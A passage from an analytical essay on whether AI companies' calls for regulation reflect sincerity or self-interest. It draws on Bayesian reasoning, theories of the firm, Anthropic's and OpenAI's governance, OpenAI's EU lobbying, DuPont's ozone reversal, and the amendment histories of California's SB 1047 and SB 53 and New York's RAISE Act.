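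On the last premise, Moore and Loewenstein point out that duty and self-interest often coincide. A doctor, for example, may earn money by giving a patient the right treatment. When the two conflict, they think self-interest often wins even though the professional is trying to behave well, because it works quickly and largely unconsciously while duty takes deliberate thought. Their account supports "are not aligned" in many cases, but not "cannot be".

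Karpf argues that if AI companies were liable for their products hacking websites, and governments strictly enforced that liability, the companies would slow themselves down. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage to other people. Without liability, the developer saves $50 million by leaving it out. If it must pay for all the damage, it saves $150 million by including the safeguard. But if victims can prove only a fifth of the damage in court, the developer expects to pay $40 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it leaves the safeguard out. Whether the developer's interest matches the public's therefore depends on the law and on how well the courts work.

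Karpf probably means that the industry won't align the two by itself, since he writes in the newsletter's next sentence that we cannot rely on it to rein in its own excesses. This claim is much more plausible, and it doesn't require any opinion about Amodei, because even a company run by a lucky believer could get a different chief executive next year. But Karpf's remedy is weakest against the catastrophes that Amodei warns about, because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

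### "He gains, so the warning is false"

Other critics connect Amodei's wealth to his warnings more directly. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* mentions Anthropic's hoped-for valuation of nearly $1 trillion alongside his warnings about open-source AI, and repeats the phrase "doom trolling". The New Republic mocked his plan to stop "the products that are making him rich" from wiping everyone out. A reader could easily conclude from either piece that the warnings must be false because he profits, though neither outlet says so outright.

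The inference fails because the danger depends on what AI systems can do, and Amodei's finances don't change that. It also leads to a contradiction. Andreessen profits if people believe AI poses no threat to human survival, and Amodei may profit if they believe it does. If a speaker's gain made a claim false, both of them would be wrong, which is impossible because AI either poses such a threat or doesn't.

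A motive does affect how much we learn from hearing the warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warns | danger is real) / P(warns | danger is not real)

Suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning is 8 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the listener should raise the estimate to 67 percent. An executive who gains from warnings might give one 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The executive's warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it should raise the listener's estimate from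 20 percent to just 27 percent.

If the executive would give the warning whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20 percent, so the listener has no reason to become more or less worried. The chance would fall below 20 percent only if the executive were more likely to give the warning when the model was safe than when it was dangerous. By the same arithmetic, an admission that hurts the speaker is more informative. A developer that reports a dangerous flaw in its own best-selling model probably wouldn't have done so if the flaw weren't there.

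Lawfare takes roughly this approach to Amodei. It notes that his stake in Anthropic may affect his analysis and recommends that policymakers consider his views with "healthy skepticism".

Sincerity should change this calculation less than people expect. Someone good at spotting liars can rule out the cynic but not the swayed believer, who isn't lying. Conviction may even help the believer persuade people. In Schwardmann's study, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side received higher scores.

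### "He is sincere, so the rule is good"

Amodei's defenders can make the opposite mistake. Even if he sincerely believes AI is dangerous and is right, it doesn't follow that governments should adopt licensing, outside evaluators or anything else he recommends. Two people equally frightened of AI could disagree about whether licensing would reduce the danger or merely move the work to another country.

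Sincere people can also be wrong about the facts. The debaters on each side came to favour different factual claims, which made them less accurate. Tournament judges who answered the same questions without a side to argue did slightly better, with a 69 percent chance of winning the accuracy prize compared with about 65 percent for the debaters.

A critic can examine a rule without settling whether its supporters are sincere or self-interested. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* has a headline about fears that "conveniently crush his competition", but it sets aside Amodei's specific motivations and argues that his proposed restrictions on open models would protect established companies. Someone could check that claim by looking at which models would fail the tests and who sells the alternatives. If the claim is correct, it counts against the restrictions however good Amodei's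 motives are.

Knowing who gains still helps the public decide what to check. If a developer helps to write a safety law, the public should look closely at the parts where its interests differ from the developer's, such as who pays the evaluators, and at what the law leaves out. Karpf's remark about harsh penalties is relevant to these omissions, because a company is unlikely to propose the liability rule that would cost it most, however sincere its chief executive is.

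Based on the bargaining experiments, a senator could also ask every executive to list the weaknesses of any rule they propose, including what their own company would gain from it. Listing weaknesses worked well for business students, but their lists stayed private. An executive writing one for the Senate would have a reason to pick weaknesses that sound harmless.

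## Public purpose and profit in one company

An executive may have more than one reason for backing a rule, and the thousands of people in a company may agree to back it for different reasons. So even if we knew exactly what Amodei and Altman believe, we would not fully know why Anthropic and OpenAI ask for regulation.

### The firm as a coalition

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, who want different things and stay as long as they get enough of them. Economists, by contrast, often treat a firm as a single person trying to make as much money as possible. Some members of the coalition want money, while others will settle for a policy, such as a promise to keep a research department open. The members never fully resolve their disagreements. Managers attend to one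 goal at a time, and the firm usually has some "slack", meaning more resources than it needs to keep everyone from leaving, which lets it pursue goals that don't quite fit together.

Safety researchers at an AI company want time and computing power to test models, while sales staff want a product to sell before a competitor has a better one. Investors want a return. Policy staff want rules the company can work under, and some already have their own policy views when they join. Dean Ball, for example, who proposed letting private bodies certify AI developers, now works at OpenAI. The founders may want all of these things at different times.

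Safety researchers, sales staff and investors at an AI company could all support a law that required tests before release. The researchers would like it because their own managers could no longer cut the tests. Sales staff might accept the delay if competitors had to wait too. Investors might prefer one predictable rule to 50 different state laws. An email from the sales department about slowing down a rival would therefore be evidence of a real motive, but not of the company's only one.

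But the groups are far from equal. Hart (2003), in *Business Is Not an Interest Group*, considers Cyert and March's theory the most promising basis for studying companies in politics, but stresses that a company is a hierarchy. Its lobbyists usually report to headquarters, which controls their budget and can fire them. They don't speak for employees the way a campaign group speaks for its members. Companies also change their positions more readily than campaign groups do, because business conditions change faster than members' convictions, so Altman's reversal on licensing looks fairly ordinary.

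### Who signed the employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. By mid-August, 1,376 people had signed it, according to Deseret News (2026).

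In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. Most of those who gave a job title were engineers or researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter and several people who sell Anthropic's products, so concern about the pace of AI extends beyond the safety teams.

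Signing was easier at some companies than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported, and Amodei signed it himself, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's 62 signatures may therefore be better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's 533. But Anthropic has far fewer employees than Google or Meta, and its large share of the signatures suggests it also attracts people who already worry about AI.

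Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to most of the signatories, who can resign but can't stop anything, though it is a reasonable objection to put to Amodei. The letter's answer is that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken. Some critics of the companies draw a much bleaker conclusion from the same premise.

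### Why profit might squeeze out everything else

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets keep the firms that make profits and eliminate the rest, whatever their managers were trying to do. In AI, the argument goes, only investors and large technology companies can pay for the computing power needed to stay at the frontier, and they will fund whichever developer promises the best return. A developer that gives up revenue for safety gets less computing power, builds worse models, and loses customers and staff. After a few years, the only companies left at the frontier are those that behave as if they cared only about profit. On this view, we should expect their policy staff to oppose costly rules or shape them to the company's advantage, even if all the staff are sincere.

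Anthropic's spending commitments could put it under a lot of commercial pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them.

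Even a small sacrifice can matter when companies grow this quickly. Suppose two developers start out the same size and one triples every year, while the other follows safety practices that limit its growth to 2.7-fold a year. After five years, the second will be 59 percent of its rival's size. If it had instead given up a tenth of its revenue once and then grown as fast as its rival, it would still be at 90 percent. The selection argument is therefore much stronger against practices that slow a company every year, such as pacing, than against a single expensive decision.

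But Alchian's firms could survive by making a profit, even if it wasn't the largest possible. Anthropic also has considerable slack for now. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that in October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from its November share sale. A company with that much cash can turn down some customers, but it might not be able to give up its place at the frontier.

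Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic won't pace itself alone, beyond taking in outside evaluators. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on this same process. That looks hypocritical, but if the selection argument is right, we would also expect it from a company that cared about safety but couldn't slow down alone without losing to its rivals. The argument gives us a reason to distrust voluntary promises, but we can't conclude from it that a request for regulation comes from greed.

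### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can make companies careless, but he thinks it can also make them more careful. In his "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and gains staff or customers because of it, which gives competitors a reason to copy it. To speed this up, Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

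This is also a selection argument, except that here the market favors careful companies. If a reputation for safety attracted such good engineers that the careful company in the example grew 3.1-fold a year, it would pull ahead of its rival. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is not a neutral source, and stories about recruits are weak evidence of what the whole industry does.

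The spread of company safety policies looks like an example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for these policies too, and 16 companies promised to produce them at the Seoul summit that same month. Writing a policy also takes little effort, so it would be stronger evidence if competitors copied something that took them months.

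Hiring records would be a better test. If Amodei is right, good candidates should accept lower pay to work for a company that adopts a costly safety practice, and competitors should copy the practice before any law requires it. If competition eliminates motives other than profit, companies should drop such practices when a less careful rival gets ahead, and investors should demand better terms from companies that keep them.

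Both mechanisms could operate at once. Recruits and customers can reward a practice only if they notice it and care about it. A business that buys an AI model will want it to be reliable, but may not pay extra to protect strangers from a cyberattack, and few customers want to wait longer for a better model. So the race to the top should work best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. Pacing is expensive and unattractive to customers, and Amodei now thinks it requires coordination across the industry.

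### Who can overrule whom

A company can also try to protect its purpose by changing who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company divides votes and profits among five classes of shares.

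| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

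Public shareholders therefore have almost no control over the company. A fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell its shares, but it can't replace the directors. That blocks one way profit could displace other motives. Anthropic still faces other financial pressures, because a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff, and it must pay its computing bills whoever controls the board.

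The founders' votes don't depend on their wealth, so they can give most of it away without losing control. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each stake would be worth about $21 billion, and the fifth each founder keeps about $4 billion. Their special share disappears only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

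The trust is supposed to represent everyone else. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's own *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* suggests that they could make sure its leaders have reasons to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. In October the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks chosen for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees.

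Earlier versions of the trust had a similar override, a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The current structure protects Anthropic's purpose fairly well from outside investors, but much less so from the founders. If the founders persuade themselves that whatever is good for Anthropic is good for humanity, the trust might not be able to stop them.

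Hardly anyone outside the company can enforce its purpose either. Under Delaware law, people harmed by a public benefit corporation can't sue its directors for balancing their interests badly. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A well-funded charity could now afford $2 million of Anthropic shares, about 22,500, and sue. But courts give directors a lot of discretion, so the charity would probably lose unless the directors' decision was outrageous.

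Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can sue over risks that a company fails to disclose, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include the warning whatever they believed. The warning is therefore not clear evidence of sincerity, though few companies would tell investors that their product might be that dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to avoid it. A company that has to reassure investors and alarm legislators may well have different people write to each audience.

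OpenAI's structure has already been through a crisis. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him along with any staff who wanted to follow. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

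Microsoft's offer was powerful only because the staff were willing to accept it, and many of them owned shares they hoped to sell soon. People often describe the outcome as a victory for investors, which leaves out the role of the staff. In Cyert and March's terms, the board had lost the support of the coalition, though it still had its legal powers.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on investors' returns. The Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, a clear example of investors selecting for profit. But after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

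The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. These safeguards are weaker because mostly the same people sit on the nonprofit's and the company's boards. But investors and staff could not take away the attorneys general's powers by threatening to leave, which is an advantage over any safeguard a company writes into its own structure.

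### OpenAI in Brussels

While Altman was publicly asking for regulation, OpenAI was trying to weaken the EU's draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, documented the company's requests using European Commission documents. The draft put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also opposed an amendment that could have classified systems as high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work.

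The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products, a separate and lighter set of duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. We can't conclude that OpenAI's paper caused the change, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

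OpenAI may have been insincere, and asked for rules in Washington because it didn't expect to get them. It could also have changed its mind after the paper, which came out eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and two months before ChatGPT. OpenAI was much less famous when the paper came out, and had less reason to worry about looking responsible.

If OpenAI's staff were divided, with lawyers and lobbyists in Brussels protecting the products while the chief executive worried about the future, that could explain some of the difference in tone. It would not explain Altman's own remark in May 2023, a week or so after the Senate hearing, that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave. If Hart is right about how companies control their lobbyists, OpenAI's staff were also unlikely to have sent the Commission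 a position paper on their own initiative.

The best explanation for OpenAI's positions in 2022 and 2023 is probably that it consistently wanted strict rules for very capable future systems, as Altman had told the senators, and light rules for the systems it was already selling. Someone who feared only very powerful AI would hold this view, and so would someone who wanted to sell GPT-3 without paying for compliance. Altman's later opposition to government approval before release fits the commercial motive better, though it has other possible explanations.

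The lobbying justifies a narrower complaint, which is that OpenAI didn't publish its Brussels paper at the time. Many people who heard Altman ask for regulation would have assumed he wanted more of it everywhere, and they would have understood him better if they could have read the paper.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the American chemical company, also fought regulation before supporting it. Its Freon business made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it lobbied to delay regulation and helped pay for the research.

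*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont changed its position. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, then modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should limit production to existing levels. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

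DuPont also had political reasons. Since the 1970s its leaders had believed that working with the government on environmental laws got better results than fighting them. It had a public promise to keep, and it expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. US producers had lost about 20 percent of the world market because of an earlier American ban on most CFC spray cans, while European companies kept selling. An international agreement would at least bind its competitors.

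DuPont's commercial reasons were just as good. CFCs were no longer very profitable, because too many factories were making them and large customers demanded discounts. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with less competition, and it was well placed to develop them. But nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs remained available. Customers could bear the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, substitutes would add $8 to $18.

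Historians disagree about which of these reasons mattered. Many accounts of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, describe companies and governments setting economics aside because of the science. DuPont said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to its economic interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules. Smith (1998) thinks DuPont treated shareholder value as its main goal throughout. In 1987 Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, welcomed a new era of "environmental statesmanship". By 1990, in a remark that Greenpeace quotes in *Du Pont*, he was saying that the industry had supported the treaty because it could then sell more profitable chemicals.

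The timing suggests that neither science nor profit alone was enough to change DuPont's position. The company had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when its CFC business was already weak, but it did not ask for limits then. In 1980, after a scientific report predicted 16 percent ozone loss, it helped organise an industry group to resist new rules. It supported limits only once it had scientific, political and commercial reasons to do so. DuPont officials denied that the company wanted to replace products whose patents had expired, as some people have suggested. The original patents dated from around 1930 and had expired long before DuPont changed its position.

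Even after the treaty, DuPont moved slowly. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after a new scientific review found that ozone was already declining, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. INSEAD (2026), a business school that teaches the case, credits the decision with speeding up the industry's change and eventually helping the ozone layer heal.

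DuPont's self-interest was clearest in the timetable it wanted. It asked for 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted the switch done in ten. Governments accepted DuPont's support for limits but later tightened the treaty well beyond what the company had asked for. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for almost all uses by 1996, ten years after DuPont changed its position.

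## How company and advocate demands changed three state AI bills

After DuPont accepted limits on CFCs, governments tightened them. State governments regulating AI have mostly done the opposite, starting with strict bills and loosening them until a governor would sign. The versions of each bill are public, as are many of the letters companies sent about them, so we can check who asked for which changes.

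### SB 1047 as the advocates wanted it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. None of them sells AI models, so they are about as close to Yandle's Baptists as anyone in this debate.

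Wiener wanted to make developers look for catastrophic capabilities before the next generation of models arrived. California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted him explaining that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 computing operations and already showed warning signs in tests. He therefore set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and also covered any model that performed about as well.

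Under the March 2024 version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone make a weapon that kills large numbers of people. It had to certify the answer, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't rule them out had to write a safety protocol, follow official guidance and be able to shut the model down. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

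Some provisions had little to do with catastrophes. Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices, and the bill barred them from anticompetitive discrimination between customers. The state would also plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and smaller companies. A start-up that bought access to a large company's model might have gained from both, which is not what one would expect in a law meant to protect large companies. (Published prices can also help a few large sellers keep an eye on each other, so the pricing rule might have backfired.)

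The new agency would also have run confidential forums where developers shared their safety practices, within the limits of antitrust law. This provision was closer to what Yandle feared from regulatory sandboxes. The forums no longer appear in the list of the agency's duties that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published in June.

That committee made the bill stricter in other ways, removing an exemption for models that developers had judged safe and adding outside audits from 2028. It also insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime. This was only partly true of the June version. No official would have decided whether a model could be released, but a developer would eventually have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing one.

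The committee also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly asked for it. One of them, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, alleged that Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal rules required. He told The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024) that the bill would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The large companies wrote long letters to legislators but said little in them about these protections.

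### Anthropic's 15 requests

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators adopted all 15 of its amendments. The main amendment would stop the state from judging safety plans in advance. Each company would design and publish its own plan, and the state could act before any harm occurred only if the company failed to publish or follow the plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court could hold the developer partly responsible if a poor plan had contributed to it, even if a customer directly caused it.

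Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. That is a good reason not to put one company's methods into law. A company that wanted to be left alone would make the same argument, but it would be unlikely to suggest, as Anthropic did, that courts hold it responsible for its customers' crimes.

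Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out the changes on behalf of one of the sponsors. Several matched Anthropic's list:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared.
- So did the penalty of perjury and the uniform prices.
- Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Courts would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan.
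- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to modify another company's model would have no duties.

Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. An existing agency took over the division's main powers and gained the power to issue binding rules for auditors. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days. It also kept a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. Anthropic had said this duplicated existing federal requirements, but the federal rule for cloud companies was then only a proposal. The checks would have cost Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's investors, more than they would have cost Anthropic.

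We can't credit all of the August changes to Anthropic, because other people wanted them too. Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rule to start-ups as well as larger companies, and describes the $10 million limit as a protection for open-source developers. Wiener had already told start-up founders that he was open to dropping the new agency.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between its own version and the original. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that the company was not certain of this. He called the compliance burden feasible for companies like Anthropic and noted that smaller ones were largely exempt. This was much weaker than what the company had offered in return for the full list, though newspapers tended to report it as support.

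### The opponents, and Elon Musk

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons and competition with China are national concerns. He also argued that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

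Wiener was nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies handling weapons risks, but he did not discuss the tests, the audits or the reporting deadline. He also did not mention the federal licence that Altman had proposed 15 months earlier. As Kwon described them, the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported would have backed the federal AI safety institute, provided shared computing for research and paid for AI education. None of that would have placed much of a burden on OpenAI. A company can sincerely prefer federal rules, but OpenAI's preference would be easier to believe if the company had also named a federal bill that imposed duties on it.

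Meta's objections were more specific. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the company's complaint that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the tests the bill required. Meta also had a commercial concern, because it gives away its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times, and could not monitor or cut off a user who misused a copy. The Markup reports Meta's argument that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of liability.

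Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this because the perjury clause punished developers for lying to the state about their models. The August amendments removed the clause. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry.

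Some opponents had little to gain. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, signed a letter with Mozilla and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, about the harm the bill could do to the open-source community. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, also opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are equally prominent, supported it. Both sides had moral arguments and commercial interests, though far more of the money was on the opponents' side.

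Elon Musk publicly supported the California bill on X, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, criticized it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Musk owned xAI, which was building models large enough that the bill would probably have covered them. His support is some evidence of sincere belief, although he may also have wanted to burden OpenAI, which he was suing. The bill would have burdened xAI at least as much, since it was newer and had less of a safety programme to build on, and Musk had been warning about AI for about a decade.

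### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for trivial tasks, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

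He rejected two of the industry's other arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he took nearly the opposite position to OpenAI's by saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", particularly if Congress did nothing.

Business groups, among others, had made the argument about small models. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had quoted a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as saying that the bill confused size with risk and that smaller models could be much more dangerous. The criticism was common, so Newsom didn't necessarily get it from the Chamber. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found 10^26 operations to be the level at which models become dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number only as a rough way to pick out the next generation of models.

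Newsom's later conduct is harder to reconcile with his explanation. If size was the wrong test, the remedy was a law that also covered dangerous small models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers, so SB 1047's strictness probably mattered more to the veto than his message suggests. He may also have changed his mind about thresholds, or decided that a crude one was acceptable in a milder law.

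### SB 53 and the September amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project.

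The bill lost several stricter provisions in September, shortly before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes and says their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and a state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature.

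They also narrowed what counts as an incident. If a thief copies a frontier model, the developer has to report the theft only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, and by then a warning may be of little use. Under another change, a developer that uses unreleased models internally must send summaries of its assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use to the state, but the public won't see them.

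The committee doesn't say which opponent wanted which change. The groups on record as opposing the bill or demanding amendments were mostly trade associations, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. But one change matches Anthropic's 2024 request to exclude contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower protections. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had asked, and it has no checks on cloud customers and no rules on pricing. Wiener may have written it that way because of Anthropic's 2024 letter, or because the governor had just vetoed SB 1047.

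Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments, citing the lessons of SB 1047. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, the company still wanted more detailed testing requirements and saw gaps in the computing threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said it could accept the new law. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7.

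The Chamber of Progress never dropped its opposition. It argued in the floor analysis by California's Senate Rules Committee (2025) that publishing safety information would erode a developer's "competitive edge" and might help attackers. It also complained about burdens on start-ups, though the law doesn't cover most of them. The argument about competitive edge counts against the idea that disclosure protects the market leaders, because the leaders have the most to disclose.

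### RAISE and the governor's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it stricter than any version of SB 53. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Anthropic's Jack Clark had made much the same complaint about the bill's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto the bill. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly,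 negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of his own.

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The industry evidently had some success, since the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

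Bores kept more than one might expect under threat of a veto. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline Anthropic had opposed in California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York also added a requirement that developers disclose who owns them. Most importantly, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. California's legislators had refused to let the attorney general even adjust a definition. The new office could make New York's law much stricter without another vote, or more lenient if companies win over its officials.

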